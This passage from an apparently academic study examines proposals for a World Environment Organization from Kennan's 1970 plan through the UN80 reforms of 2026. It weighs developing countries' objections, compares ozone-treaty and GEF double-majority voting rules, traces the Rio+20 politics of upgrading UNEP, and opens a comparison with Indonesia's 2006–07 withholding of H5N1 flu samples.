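An organization based in the South can still answer mainly to the North. Developing countries have therefore also asked who would vote in a WEO, how much each vote would count, and which governments could afford to send delegates to its meetings. The earliest plan for such a body excluded developing countries altogether.

### Kennan's club of industrial countries

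In *To Prevent a World Wasteland*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1970, Kennan (1971) proposed a club of roughly ten leading industrial nations, communist and non-communist, together with the Scandinavian and perhaps the Benelux countries. These governments would fund an International Environmental Agency, and their academies of science would staff it so that scientists rather than diplomats made the decisions. Kennan thought the agency might eventually cost a hundredth as much as its sponsors' armed forces.

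The agency would collect information, coordinate research and advise governments on standards. Kennan thought its most important task was to make and enforce rules for places that no state governs, such as the high seas, outer space and perhaps the polar regions. He expected this to require seabed licences and possibly patrol ships.

He left out poorer countries because the industrial nations caused most of the pollution and had the money and science to correct it. Universal membership would bring in many countries that in his view "could contribute very little", and it would slow every decision. (Supporters of closed groups of leading AI powers reason in much the same way.)

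Kennan concluded that the North should decide because it had caused most of the damage. Southern governments agreed that it had, but concluded that it should pay. Kennan's argument is reasonable for the members' own factories and cars, but much weaker for the oceans, where outsiders have as much at stake. In December 1970 the UN General Assembly took the opposite view of the deep seabed and declared it the common heritage of mankind.

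Others besides Kennan looked to bodies run by rich countries. *Before UNEP* (Borowy, 2019) describes how NATO, the OECD and the UN's economic commission for Europe competed to lead environmental policy before the Stockholm conference of 1972. Almost no developing country belonged to any of the three.

Many developing countries expected the wealthy states to dominate the conference as well, according to Dialogue Earth. In June 1970 India and Nigeria welcomed environmental cooperation but insisted that it must not hinder their economic development. João Augusto de Araújo Castro, Brazil's ambassador in Washington, complained in 1972 that the remedies proposed for the whole world were based only on the experience of developed countries.

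Governments did not adopt Kennan's plan. When they set up UNEP's council in 1972, they gave 39 of its 58 seats to Africa, Asia and Latin America. This gave developing countries a majority in UNEP, although UNEP controlled little money and few rules. A WEO could give developing countries a say over more decisions, but they could lose their majority if donors demanded extra votes in return for a larger budget.

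### Biermann's case that the South would gain

Biermann (2002), in *Strengthening Green Global Governance in a Disparate World Society*, argues that developing countries in particular would benefit from a World Environment Organization (WEO). One reason he gives is that it would provide a high-level forum in which they could combine their bargaining power against the major industrialized countries. At present, a country that cares most about desertification and one that cares most about toxic waste make their demands in different meetings. In a single forum, each could support the other's demand in return for help with its own.

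Oberthür and Gehring (2004), in *Reforming International Environmental Governance*, doubt that such trades would achieve much. A trade requires each side to want something the other can give. This is common in international trade talks because countries export different goods. But the United States was resisting action on most global environmental issues at the time, so adding more of them to the agenda gave it nothing to gain. Other countries also could not credibly threaten to stop protecting the ozone layer unless the United States cut its greenhouse gas emissions, since they would harm themselves at least as much. Combined talks are also slow. The trade round that created the WTO took about eight years, and the conference that wrote the law of the sea took nine.

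This is a good argument against trading one environmental measure for another. It is less convincing against the trades developing countries usually want, in which they agree to protect something in return for money, technology or market access. The 1994 desertification treaty came out of a similar bargain, but developing countries secured it without a WEO.

The law of the sea shows that a large package deal can be fragile. In 1982 developing countries won an international authority for deep seabed mining, with rules that required mining companies to share their technology. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrialized countries stayed out. In 1994 governments revised the rules and dropped that requirement. Developing countries had won favourable terms by pooling their votes, but then had to renegotiate them with the countries that had the ships and the capital.

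Biermann's case also rests on the number of separate meetings. In *The Organization of the Impossible*, von Moltke (2001) reports that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that follows environmental talks, covered 130 to 150 days of negotiations a year, counting only the largest global ones. Chee and Khor note that many developing countries send one or two people, and often send the same officials to meetings for several treaties. These officials must also write a separate national report for each treaty.

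According to Stakeholder Forum's *Reforming Global Environmental Governance*, Biermann wants committees of a single organization to negotiate new treaties, and he wants a common reporting format to reduce paperwork for developing countries. A WEO in one city would also let a government keep permanent representatives there to follow all the treaties. Chee and Khor list this and closer coordination among developing countries as advantages of bringing the secretariats together.

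They also caution that holding several conferences in a row makes for a very long session, which wears out a two-person delegation. Because the North has more staff and money, it might also dominate a central organization even more easily than it dominates the separate treaties.

The more talks take place at the same time, the less of them a small delegation can follow. Suppose the negotiations last 140 days a year and divide into five simultaneous groups, which makes 700 group-days. Two delegates who attend every day can cover 280 of them, or 40%, while five delegates can cover them all. Moving all the talks to one city would save air fares but leave these figures unchanged, unless the organization also limited the number of parallel groups.

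Governments have tried something similar with three treaties on chemicals and hazardous waste. The treaties share a secretariat, and since 2013 governments have held their conferences one after another in the same place. This saves officials some travel and did not require a WEO. But the joint conferences last about two weeks and still split into parallel groups, so small delegations continue to miss part of the talks.

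Biermann expects a World Environment Organization (WEO) to help the South win aid for environmental programmes in regions and industries that globalization has passed by. He also wants the WEO to give private groups a formal role that better balances their views. According to Chee and Khor, Northern institutes now dominate the research, publications and policy proposals on environmental governance. Reserving places for Southern groups would help them be heard, but they would still need money for their own research.

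### Does fragmentation favour powerful states?

Eyal Benvenisti, a legal scholar, and George Downs, a political scientist, gave Biermann's side a more general argument in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007). They argued that powerful states keep control by preferring many narrow agreements to a few broad ones. These states negotiate at occasional conferences, avoid creating strong secretariats or courts, and move a subject to another forum when weaker states begin to get their way.

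Narrow agreements make it hard for weak states to trade support across subjects or to build lasting coalitions. Only a large foreign ministry can keep track of dozens of forums and choose the one that suits it. Nobody has to answer for the result, because it looks like the sum of many unrelated decisions.

In the 1970s and early 1980s, for example, developing countries used their numbers in the UN's intellectual property organization to press for weaker patent rules. The United States and its allies then moved the issue to global trade talks, where they had more leverage, and which produced the TRIPS agreement.

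The environmental record is less one-sided. Von Moltke describes how governments repeatedly kept climate policy and environmental finance away from UNEP, partly because they feared a powerful environmental agency. But developing countries also choose their forums. In 1990 they wanted the General Assembly to oversee the climate negotiations because all of them had a seat there. They obtained their best terms ever in a narrow agreement, the ozone treaty, because rich countries needed China and India to join it.

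Oberthür and Gehring consider fragmentation a strength. Most global environmental treaties protect something that benefits all their members, so governments can make each one work without linking it to the others. This does not refute Benvenisti and Downs, because separate treaties may be good for the ozone layer and still leave a small country with little influence over most of them.

### The case against reorganizing

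Najam supports most of the South's demands but opposed a WEO in *The Case Against a New International Environmental Organization* (2003). He argued that environmental policy suffered from a lack of political will and from distrust between North and South, and that advocates of a WEO were treating these as problems of organization. In his view, the North had not kept its Rio promises, and reorganizing institutions would not make it keep them.

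In *Global Environmental Governance*, Najam, Papa and Taiyab (2006) write that the system needs reform because it has outgrown its design, not because it has failed. They want governments to work with the existing institutions. They also accept that maintaining the system takes so much effort that it distracts from protecting the environment. Biermann makes a similar complaint about the meetings but prefers a different remedy.

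Supporters of Biermann's view can reply that institutions affect trust. Developing countries trusted the ozone treaty's fund more than the Global Environment Facility (GEF) partly because they had an equal say in running it. But the order of events supports Najam, because rich countries already wanted the South to join the ozone treaty and offered the equal say to get its cooperation. There is little evidence that a good voting rule can create a bargain, though it can make an existing one last.

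Calestous Juma objected mainly to the cost and delay. His July 2000 newspaper article *Stunting Green Progress* responded to Lionel Jospin, the French prime minister, who had just called for a WEO. Juma thought that problems as different as global warming and the protection of endangered species needed specialized institutions, and that a single agency would be too cumbersome to work because the environment touches nearly every human activity. He attributed weak international rules largely to governments' failure to enforce their own environmental laws, and compared Jospin's plan to building a bigger Titanic. In *The Perils of Centralizing Global Environmental Governance* (2000), he added that a new organization would add a layer of bureaucracy to the existing ones.

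Whether a World Environment Organization (WEO) would add a layer of bureaucracy depends on its design. A new body alongside UNEP and the treaties certainly would, but converting UNEP into a specialized agency would not necessarily do so. A WEO that absorbed the treaties might even remove some bureaucracy, but only after each treaty's members had agreed, and those negotiations would cause the delay Juma feared. Von Moltke suggests some cheaper improvements. For example, governments could review each country's record under all its environmental treaties at once and share one body for scientific assessment. The joint reviews would save small ministries a good deal of work.

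Oberthür and Gehring question whether an organization as such adds anything. Treaties already have secretariats, regular meetings and decision-making procedures. Some, such as the treaty on trade in endangered species, let members decide important matters by majority vote. In their view, only new decision-making rules or a new division of subjects among the institutions can make a difference. They apply this test to three designs.

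| Model | What it would change | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Puts the treaties under one roof, with their own meetings and rules intact | Mostly symbolic, with small savings |
| World Trade Organization | Merges the treaties' conferences into large negotiating rounds | Too complex, and gives countries more reasons to stay out |
| European Union | Adds majority voting, strong supervision and independent bodies | Could work well, but states will not give up that much power |

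Some critics of a world environment organization (WEO) conclude that none can be realistic, significant and beneficial at the same time. Their argument is strong on whether a WEO would better protect the environment, but it barely addresses who would have influence. The "small savings" of a modest WEO, such as shared reporting and a common secretariat, matter much more to a government that sends two people to negotiations than to one with a large staff. The case for a modest WEO may therefore be stronger on fairness than on environmental results.

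### Double majorities in the ozone treaty and the GEF

A double-majority rule requires a majority in each of two groups, or a majority of both members and financial contributions. The original Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, let members tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote if the countries in favour accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of those chemicals. Industrialized countries consumed most of them, so they could block any change.

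In 1990 governments replaced this condition with a requirement that a two-thirds vote include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other members present and voting. The result binds every member, including those that voted against it, and a country that cannot accept it has to leave the treaty. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The committee that runs the treaty's fund has seven members from each side and uses a similar rule.

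The GEF adopted another version when governments restructured it in 1994. Its council has 32 members, 16 from developing countries, 14 from industrialized countries and two from the former communist countries of Europe and Central Asia. If the council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of donors that have supplied 60% of the contributions. Chee and Khor describe this as a marriage of the World Bank's "one dollar one vote" with the UN's one country, one vote. In *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, Jakobeit considers whether this system could serve as a model for the Bank.

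Members of both institutions usually decide by consensus. The voting rules still matter, because a government that knows it would lose a vote has a reason to compromise beforehand.

### Who could block a decision

The differences are clearer in a hypothetical WEO with 150 members, 120 from the South and 30 from the North, and a budget of $1 billion. The North pays $900 million, including $250 million from the largest donor and $200 million from the second largest. Every member attends and votes.

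| Rule | Votes needed | Who can pass a decision alone | Smallest group on each side that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote, two-thirds majority | 100 members | The South | South: 51 members; North: none |
| Votes by contribution, 60% majority | Donors of $600 million | The North | South: none; North: the two largest donors |
| Double majority as in the ozone treaty | 100 members, including 61 from the South and 16 from the North | Neither | South: 51 members; North: 15 members |
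| Double majority as in the GEF | 90 members, and donors of $600 million | Neither | South: 61 members; North: the two largest donors |

Suppose all 30 Northern members and 25 Southern ones want to restrict timber exports. They have only 55 votes but supply more than $900 million, so the proposal passes under voting by contribution and fails under the other three rules. If all 120 Southern members want to double the North's payments and the North opposes this, the proposal passes only under one state, one vote.

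The double majorities protect both North and South, but not equally. Under the ozone treaty's rule, 15 Northern countries can block a decision, while it takes 51 Southern countries to do the same. Under the GEF's rule, two rich countries can block a decision if their contributions are large enough. Southern countries have to stay united to use their veto, which gives the G77 an important role.

A double majority also protects the South as a group, but not each of its members. If 40 of the 120 Southern members were small island states, they could not block a decision on their own under either rule. Oil exporters and other larger economies could outvote them within the Southern group. How the groups are defined matters for the same reason. South Korea and Singapore count as developing countries under the ozone treaty, although both are now rich.

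Voting by contribution is the worst of these rules for the South, and there is some evidence that it affects who gets the money. The World Inequality Database (2026) finds that about 70% of World Bank lending goes to countries aligned with the G7, the group of seven large industrialized democracies. These countries have only 52% of the developing world's population. Powerful shareholders may be rewarding their allies, but some governments may also align with the G7 in order to borrow.

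### What a voting rule can and cannot settle

Under a double majority, developing countries could prevent a WEO from adopting trade sanctions or standards that they considered unfair. They could also keep the headquarters in Nairobi if the founding treaty required a double majority to move it. But they could not stop the World Bank from attaching conditions to its loans or the European Union from charging importers for carbon, because a WEO would not make those decisions.

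A voting rule can give developing countries an equal say over which projects a fund supports, but it cannot determine how much donors contribute. The same limit applies in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote. In 1985 the US Congress voted to reduce American payments to the UN unless large contributors received votes on budget matters in proportion to what they paid. The Assembly kept equal voting, but in 1986 it agreed to seek consensus on the budget, which in practice gave the United States much more influence than its single vote did.

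The argument over environment and development is only partly about votes. Southern members could block a programme that ignored poverty, but no voting rule would bring finance ministers to the meetings or make them carry out what environment ministers had agreed. The distrust Najam describes would also remain if donors kept breaking their promises, however fairly members had voted on them.

Countries also have to attend meetings to use their votes. The ozone treaty's rule refers to members "present and voting", so a country that cannot afford the journey has no vote. The UN climate secretariat pays for one or two delegates from each eligible developing country, but the money comes from voluntary contributions and often runs short. A WEO with assessed contributions could cover these travel costs from its regular budget. Much of the outcome also depends on who writes the first draft. Chee and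 Khor report that most of the experts who advise on the treaties come from the North, even where the South has qualified people.

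## What happened to the reform proposals, 1997 to 2026

Every round of talks since 1997 has stalled on whether to create a WEO, so governments have never reached the question of its voting rules. Developing countries helped stop some of the proposals but supported others, so the common explanation that the South blocked a WEO is incomplete. Three developing countries co-sponsored the 1997 call, and in 2012 the African Group asked for a specialized agency while the United States refused.

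### The four-country call of 1997

In June 1997 the UN General Assembly held a special session to review progress since the Rio Earth Summit. German Chancellor Helmut Kohl initiated a joint appeal with Brazil, South Africa and Singapore, according to The Japan Times' *Four nations urge U.N. to work on environment* (1997).

In *Global Initiative on Sustainable Development*, Kohl, Cardoso and colleagues (1997) proposed that the UN first reform UNEP to make it "the world's environmental conscience", and that governments consider, in the medium term, an umbrella organization that would include UNEP. The four leaders did not call for a WEO immediately, but they did want to amend the UN Charter to make sustainable development one of the UN's purposes. This was a harder request than a new agency, because a Charter amendment needs ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five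 permanent members of the Security Council.

Kohl's partners got much of what the South usually asked for. The declaration endorsed common but differentiated responsibilities, technology transfer and "adequate financial resources", without specifying an amount. It kept the Commission on Sustainable Development as the lead forum. It also called for industrialized countries alone to make binding cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, to 15% below 1990 levels by 2010.

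The appeal came late, as governments had been drafting the session's final text since February (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 1997). The text they adopted supported UNEP as the UN's principal environmental body but created no umbrella organization. Russia preferred to divide the work more rationally among existing bodies, according to the UN record of the session. In 1999 the General Assembly added a yearly forum for environment ministers and a group to coordinate UN agencies. With both decisions, governments acted on only the more modest half of the declaration.

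No government put a WEO to a decision in 1997, so the South did not block one. But the three Southern sponsors spoke only for themselves, and all were richer than most members of the G77.

### The ministerial talks of 2001–02

In May 2000, environment ministers meeting in Malmö, Sweden, asked for a review of whether the UN needed a much stronger environmental structure. UNEP's council then set up a group open to all governments, which met six times between April 2001 and February 2002.

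For these talks, UNEP wrote a paper on the existing system, which the UN later published together with Berruga and Maurer's *Talking points IEG, February 2007* (2007). UNEP estimated that governments had concluded more than 500 environmental treaties and other agreements, nearly 60% of them since 1972. Some European countries belonged to as many as 65. The treaty secretariats told UNEP that they saw room for cooperation within groups of related treaties, for example among their scientific bodies, which would be much less than a merger.

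The claim that the South blocked reform fits this round best. Chee and Khor, who worried about enforcement, money and development, reported that most of the group in these talks did not favour a new institution, and von Moltke found little Southern interest. But the United States did not want a new organization either, so Southern consent alone would not have produced one with universal support.

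In February 2002 the ministers agreed on a reform package in Cartagena, Colombia. They gave the yearly forum a larger role in policy and called for better science, closer coordination between treaties and more help for developing countries. To steady UNEP's income, they agreed on the voluntary scale of payments that it still uses. They could not agree whether to open UNEP's council to every UN member. The Johannesburg summit endorsed the package later that year, and in 2004 governments meeting in Bali added a plan for technology support and training.

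On paper, this was a reasonable result for the South because it promised practical help without a new source of obligations. It was also a poor test of the incremental approach that opponents of a WEO preferred. Five years later, the diplomats running the next round of talks were still asking why governments found the Cartagena and Bali decisions so hard to carry out.

### France's campaign and the 46 governments

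France took over as the main sponsor. In 2003 it set up an informal working group of 26 countries to study how UNEP could become a UNEO, a specialized agency that would leave the treaties legally independent.

At the 2005 World Summit, heads of government agreed to "explore the possibility of a more coherent institutional framework" for the environment. The agreement allowed for a more integrated structure, provided it built on existing institutions and treaty bodies. France could read this as leaving room for a UNEO, while opponents of a UNEO could read it as ruling out any fundamental change.

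In February 2007 President Jacques Chirac held a conference in Paris, where 46 states signed a declaration in favour of turning UNEP into a full member of the UN system, according to a policy briefing by Kostakos. Haya Rashed Al Khalifa of Bahrain, then president of the General Assembly, supported stronger environmental governance but told the conference that the Assembly was the right place to settle the matter.

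The forty-six states that signed made up about a quarter of the UN's 192 members at the time. They included developing countries, so the division did not follow North–South lines. The United States, China and India did not sign. Without them, a UNEO would have lacked the UN's largest contributor and the world's two most populous countries. Brazil soon afterwards sought support for its own plan, an umbrella body for both environment and development. It objected more to limiting reform to the environment than to reform itself.

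The campaign also depended heavily on one sponsor. Chirac had championed the idea since 1998, and he left office three months after the conference. His successor kept the policy, but unlike Kohl in 1997, France never recruited a large developing country to lead the campaign with it.

### The Mexican–Swiss consultations

While France collected signatures, the General Assembly was exploring the question the 2005 summit had left open. In January 2006 its president, Jan Eliasson of Sweden, asked ambassadors Enrique Berruga of Mexico and Peter Maurer of Switzerland to consult all members. They held meetings in New York and travelled to Nairobi, Geneva and later Paris.

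Delegates agreed that environmental damage was continuing, that UNEP's income was unpredictable, and that the number of meetings and reports overburdened governments, but they disagreed about how to fix these problems. Berruga and Maurer distinguished "incrementalists", who wanted to improve the present system, from "transformers", who thought that only a new institution could carry out the reforms. The transformers had several models in mind, including a UNEO, a looser network, and a legal framework covering all the UN's environmental bodies and treaties.

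In June 2006 the co-chairs reported hearing fears that a stronger system might create new trade barriers, draw attention away from poverty, or weaken the wider commitment to sustainable development. These fears closely match the South's older objections, although the co-chairs did not name the governments that raised them. They did report that North and South differed on whether to put more emphasis on making countries comply with treaties or on helping them acquire the means to comply.

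The United States gave the most complete rejection on file in its written reply to the co-chairs. It praised the existing system as specialized, flexible and relatively efficient. It warned that a central organization would be slow, costly and "authoritarian", and rejected putting the present system under an overarching institution. It asked instead for more decentralization, shorter and less frequent meetings, and joint accounting and purchasing for similar treaties. It also defended voluntary funding, arguing that funding should depend on performance.

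The American arguments about bureaucracy resemble Juma's, and some of the proposals would have helped small delegations. But the defence of voluntary funding also concerns who controls the money, because assessed contributions would have obliged the United States to pay a share even for programmes it disliked. An upgraded UNEP therefore threatened a large donor's influence, much as a donor-run WEO threatened the South's.

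Many governments had not settled their own positions. The co-chairs urged delegations in New York to consult their capitals and their colleagues in Nairobi, because representatives of the same country did not always give the same message. Diplomats in New York usually answer to foreign ministries, while environment ministers handle UNEP, so a country could favour reform in one city and resist it in the other.

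The co-chairs also asked the transformers why a new institution would make governments carry out earlier decisions that they had not carried out so far. Najam had raised much the same question in opposing a WEO. Supporters could point to a steadier budget and a larger staff, but neither was certain.

By June 2007 Claude Heller, who had succeeded Berruga, and Maurer had written an options paper. It proposed practical improvements for the Assembly's next session and left more ambitious changes for later. The co-chairs drafted a resolution in 2008 but reported early in 2009 that they could not get consensus even on the practical improvements. Because they worked by consensus, one determined government could block the resolution, and both camps had doubters.

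### Rio+20 and the split in the G77

Environment ministers tried again through UNEP's council. In 2010 a group chaired by Kenya and Finland identified five options, which Kostakos lists: improving UNEP, creating an umbrella body for sustainable development, founding a specialized agency or World Environment Organization (WEO), reforming the UN's Economic and Social Council and its Commission on Sustainable Development, and streamlining existing institutions. The choice passed to the UN Conference on Sustainable Development (Rio+20), held in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012.

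By then Africa had taken a leading role in the campaign. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–22 June 2012* (2012), the European Union and the African Group called for a UNEO throughout the negotiations, while the United States, Canada, Japan "and others" opposed it. Among the large developing countries, Brazil and India preferred to strengthen UNEP as a programme. The two groups in favour had 81 of the UN's 193 members (54 African and 27 EU), 16 short of a majority.

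The promise to keep the headquarters in Nairobi had helped win over African governments, and Kenya stood to host a full agency. President Macky Sall of Senegal told the conference that Africa expected it to turn UNEP into a specialized agency or even a global environmental agency.

The G77 could not adopt a common line for or against a UNEO because its largest regional group, the African countries, wanted one and other leading members did not. It could agree on strengthening UNEP, which left the legal form open and members free to ask for more. Doran, Paul and colleagues (2012) reported from the meeting that Algeria, which held the chair, recommended the compromise text on 19 June as the "optimum outcome possible", despite being an African country itself. It reserved every delegation's right to state its own view.

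Speaking for the African Group, the Republic of Congo asked the conference to "decide" to upgrade UNEP instead of inviting the General Assembly to act, and complained that "the child hasn't been given a name". According to Raman's report for the Third World Network, *Final text of outcome document adopted*, Kenya also wanted the new name decided in Rio. Norway supported creating a UNEO in the years to come. Nigeria said that countries build what they want in stages. It opposed reopening the text, as did Egypt on behalf of the Arab Group, so African governments differed over tactics even though they shared the aim.

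The United States replied that governments had agreed to neither a specialized agency nor a change of name, and that raising the subject again would reopen other difficult parts of the document. The threat mattered because the G77 had won a reaffirmation of common but differentiated responsibilities, a process for writing the Sustainable Development Goals, and further talks on finance and technology. An African push for a UNEO could have put these gains at risk for members that cared little about UNEP's legal form.

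The leaders of Kenya, Niger and France still asked for a UNEO in their speeches on 20 June, and delegates speculated for two days about whether anyone would try to change the text. According to Raman's *Rio+20*, no one did, and the conference adopted the document without objection on 22 June. The European Union promised to keep working for a UNEO on an equal footing with other UN organizations.

The South still had strong objections in Rio about who pays, who gains and who decides, but they mostly concerned parts of the text other than UNEP's status. These disputes set North against South, whereas UNEP's status divided governments within each group. The G77 left one negotiating session in protest at the lack of progress on money and technology. It resisted European language on a "green economy" because it did not want others to prescribe a single model of development. When governments discussed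 conditions on aid, the European Union, the United States and Japan insisted on criticizing only "unwarranted" ones. At the close, China complained about trade measures and technology transfer.

Parts of the UN whose mandates the proposals touched were uneasy too, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes a flurry of faxes and memos from them. This is better evidence of alarm than of influence, because UN officials have no vote and it is hard to trace any government's position to their lobbying.

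### Paragraph 88 and the UN Environment Assembly

The compromise is in paragraph 88 of the outcome document, where governments committed to strengthening UNEP and invited the General Assembly to adopt a resolution with eight elements.

| What governments wanted for UNEP | What followed |
|---|---|
| (a) A council open to all UN members, and more accountability to them | The General Assembly agreed in December 2012 and renamed the council the UN Environment Assembly in March 2013 |
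| (b) Secure, adequate and increased money from the UN's regular budget and voluntary contributions | The regular budget pays more than before, but voluntary payments still dominate |
| (c) A stronger voice in UN coordination, and the lead in writing UN-wide environmental strategies | UN bodies accepted a common framework in 2016, which does not bind them |
| (d) A closer link between science and policy | UNEP continued its global assessments and launched the seventh in December 2025 |
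| (e) Sharing of environmental information and more public awareness | UNEP continued work it was already doing |
| (f) Training for countries, and easier access to technology | UNEP took on the climate treaty's technology centre in 2013, but received no large new fund |
| (g) Headquarters functions brought together in Nairobi, and stronger regional offices | Nairobi's position became more secure, although some staff stayed in Paris and Geneva |
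| (h) Active participation by private groups and others with an interest | Governments tried to agree on a new policy and failed in 2016 |

The General Assembly acted within six months, so the word "invite" mattered less than the African Group had feared. The lack of legal change had a greater effect, because it left UNEP a programme without assessed contributions of its own.

Several of the eight elements address Southern objections. Element (g) protects Nairobi's position, element (f) promises technology, and element (a) gives every government a seat. Universal membership did not greatly change the balance between North and South, because developing countries had already held 67% of the seats on the old council and the G77's members make up about 69% of the UN. Small states gained most, since they no longer had to wait for a turn on the council, though they still had to get a delegate to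 Nairobi.

The UN Environment Assembly first met in June 2014. It cannot adopt binding rules, but it can start negotiations towards them, and in 2022 it launched talks on a treaty against plastic pollution. Charnovitz had argued that governments could strengthen UNEP without changing its legal status. Paragraph 88 supports him on membership and authority to convene, but much less on money, which UNEP still has to ask for.

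### The Global Pact for the Environment

France next proposed a treaty instead of a new organization. In 2017 French lawyers drafted a Global Pact for the Environment, which would collect the main principles of environmental law and make them binding everywhere. The principles included the right to a healthy environment and the rule that polluters pay. President Emmanuel Macron took the draft to the UN.

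In May 2018 the General Assembly voted by 143 to 5, with 7 abstentions, to examine whether such a text was needed. The United States, Russia, Turkey, Syria and the Philippines voted against. Those abstaining included Iran, Malaysia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The great majority of developing countries, including Brazil, China and India, voted in favour.

A working group met three times in Nairobi in 2019. Its members could not agree on whether environmental law had gaps that a single treaty should fill, and some feared that renegotiating old principles would weaken them. They recommended a political declaration, and governments adopted a non-binding one in March 2022 for UNEP's fiftieth anniversary.

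The Pact would have created no headquarters to fight over and no large budget, but governments still reduced it to a declaration. Part of the resistance to a WEO therefore probably comes from a general reluctance to accept binding environmental duties, which a generous funding plan or a guarantee for Nairobi would not remove.

### The seventh Assembly and American disengagement

The UN Environment Assembly held its seventh session in Nairobi in December 2025. The United States, which had stepped back from the talks, was the only member that did not sign the ministers' declaration, according to Dialogue Earth. Governments still adopted 11 resolutions and UNEP's strategy for 2026–2029. Delegates from Africa and Latin America called the agreements a victory.

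The Dominican Republic, supported by Barbados, Jamaica, Ghana and Sierra Leone, proposed a resolution on sargassum, a floating seaweed that reached the Caribbean and West Africa in record amounts in 2025 and harmed tourism and marine life. Claudia Taboada, its only delegate, said that some countries had tried to undermine the text, and she regretted that it did not call the blooms a crisis. A one-person delegation can thus put a regional problem on the Assembly's agenda, though it may have to accept weaker wording.

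In the same forum, countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels accepted UNEP's strategy only if it dropped its recognition of the links between human rights, gender and the environment. Andrés Del Castillo, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, thought this limited what UNEP could do. Because the assembly seeks consensus, a determined minority can extract concessions whether or not the United States takes part.

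On 7 January 2026 the United States announced that it would withdraw from 31 UN bodies, but not from UNEP. American disengagement removes one of the most consistent opponents from the discussion, but it also weakens the case for a larger organization, because other governments would have to pay for it. So far it has not led to a decision to upgrade UNEP. This is weak evidence that American opposition was not the only obstacle, since few governments would found an agency in a year of budget cuts.

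### The environmental proposals in UN80

UN80, the cost-cutting reform that is moving UN posts to Nairobi, has revived the older idea of rearranging existing institutions. The environmental ideas under discussion are closer cooperation between UNEP and the treaty secretariats, and a better link between science and policy. An Inter Press Service article on UN80 suggests dealing with the world's linked environmental crises as "three coherent families" instead of one agenda. The families appear to be climate change, biodiversity loss and pollution. This approach is close to von Moltke's clustering.

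In September 2026 UN80 was "coming to a head", with recommendations on almost every part of the UN's work, according to the same article. The General Assembly had already agreed to merge two of the UN's training institutes. UNEP remained a programme, and the large environmental treaties kept their own governing bodies. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to take up whatever members have not decided by then.

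The Secretary-General can reorganize his own secretariat, but merging treaty secretariats would still require the consent of each treaty's parties, the obstacle Juma described. Developing countries also have reason to ask whether the savings will pay for more help or simply reduce what donors owe. Clustering under a shrinking budget is very different from the stronger, Northern-funded UNEP that Chee and Khor wanted in 2001.

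### How much the South's objections explain

The South's distributional objections explain much of why a World Environment Organization lacked broad support up to 2007. They were prominent in the talks of 2001–02, and the co-chairs heard them again in 2006. They also shaped later proposals, which left out trade sanctions and included a promise to keep the headquarters in Nairobi.

Developing countries' objections explain much less of the result in 2012. If every developing country had dropped its objections in Rio, the United States, Canada and Japan would still have opposed a specialized agency, and the conference decided by consensus. If the United States had agreed instead, Brazil and India might have held out for a while, but they would have had to resist the African Group inside the G77 and the European Union outside it, without an American refusal to rely on. American opposition was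 therefore probably the larger obstacle that year, though this is a judgement about a hypothetical negotiation.

Despite American resistance, willing governments could still have founded an organization without the reluctant ones, as Germany did in renewable energy. In January 2009, 75 states signed the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency in Bonn. Neither the United States nor China was among them, though the United States signed some months later. The supporters of a UNEO could have tried the same. But they wanted to convert UNEP, which belongs to all UN members, and they evidently did not want a UNEO enough to accept the small budget or high dues of an agency without the largest economies.

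The agencies and treaty bodies influenced the proposals less visibly. In the 2006 consultations, all delegations insisted that the environmental treaties remain legally independent. Sponsors accepted this early and stopped proposing that a WEO absorb the treaties. This made the plan easier to accept but removed its main answer to fragmentation. Governments were left arguing over a change of status whose benefits Charnovitz, Oberthür and Gehring had good reason to doubt. Because the plan offered only modest benefits, a few opponents could be enough to defeat it.

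Divisions within the South kept the G77 from either opposing or demanding a UNEO as a group. In 2012 a united G77 could have outvoted the United States in the General Assembly, where resolutions do not need American consent. But its members preferred to use their bargaining power to seek money, technology and the development goals, which more of them wanted.

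## The same disputes over pandemics, nuclear technology and solar geoengineering

Developing countries won funding for joining the ozone treaty because the North needed them in it, but they had no such bargaining power in the debate on UNEP's legal status. Refusing to cooperate gives a government bargaining power only if others need what it is withholding and cannot easily get it elsewhere. The refusal must also harm the government less than it harms the others, or they will not believe the threat. Talks on pandemics, nuclear weapons and solar geoengineering test this well because developing countries had very different things to withhold in each.

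### Indonesia stops sending flu samples

For decades, national laboratories had sent flu viruses to a WHO network, which tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. No treaty required this. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) reports that Indonesia was apparently reacting to an Australian company's vaccine, which used a strain Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged patent applications on modified versions of shared viruses, made without the consent of the countries that had supplied them. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the vaccines companies made from them.

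Indonesia was in a strong position because bird flu had hit it hard and nobody else could supply its strains. WHO needed the strains to track the virus and keep diagnostic tests up to date. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build up vaccine production. The offer averaged only $3 million per country and did not end the dispute.

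Both sides appealed to international law. Indonesia drew on the 1992 biodiversity treaty, which gives states control over the genetic resources in their territory. The United States replied that WHO's revised health regulations, which took effect in June 2007, obliged every country to share samples without preconditions. But the regulations mention only "public health information", and it is debatable whether a virus sample counts as information.

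Fidler thinks the biodiversity treaty fits viruses badly. It was meant to protect plants and animals that people had looked after, whereas Indonesia had done nothing to cultivate H5N1 and wanted to get rid of it. This is a good argument about the treaty's purpose, but it does not answer the complaint about fairness. He also points to a possible compromise: countries would have to share samples for surveillance but could still negotiate over what companies owe for using them in vaccines.

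In May 2007 WHO's members agreed at the last minute on a resolution that recognized states' rights over their biological resources. It asked WHO to set up a vaccine stockpile and work out rules for sharing viruses and benefits. According to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, a paper critical of Indonesia, the country resumed some sharing that September and had gained support from other developing countries, including some in Asia.

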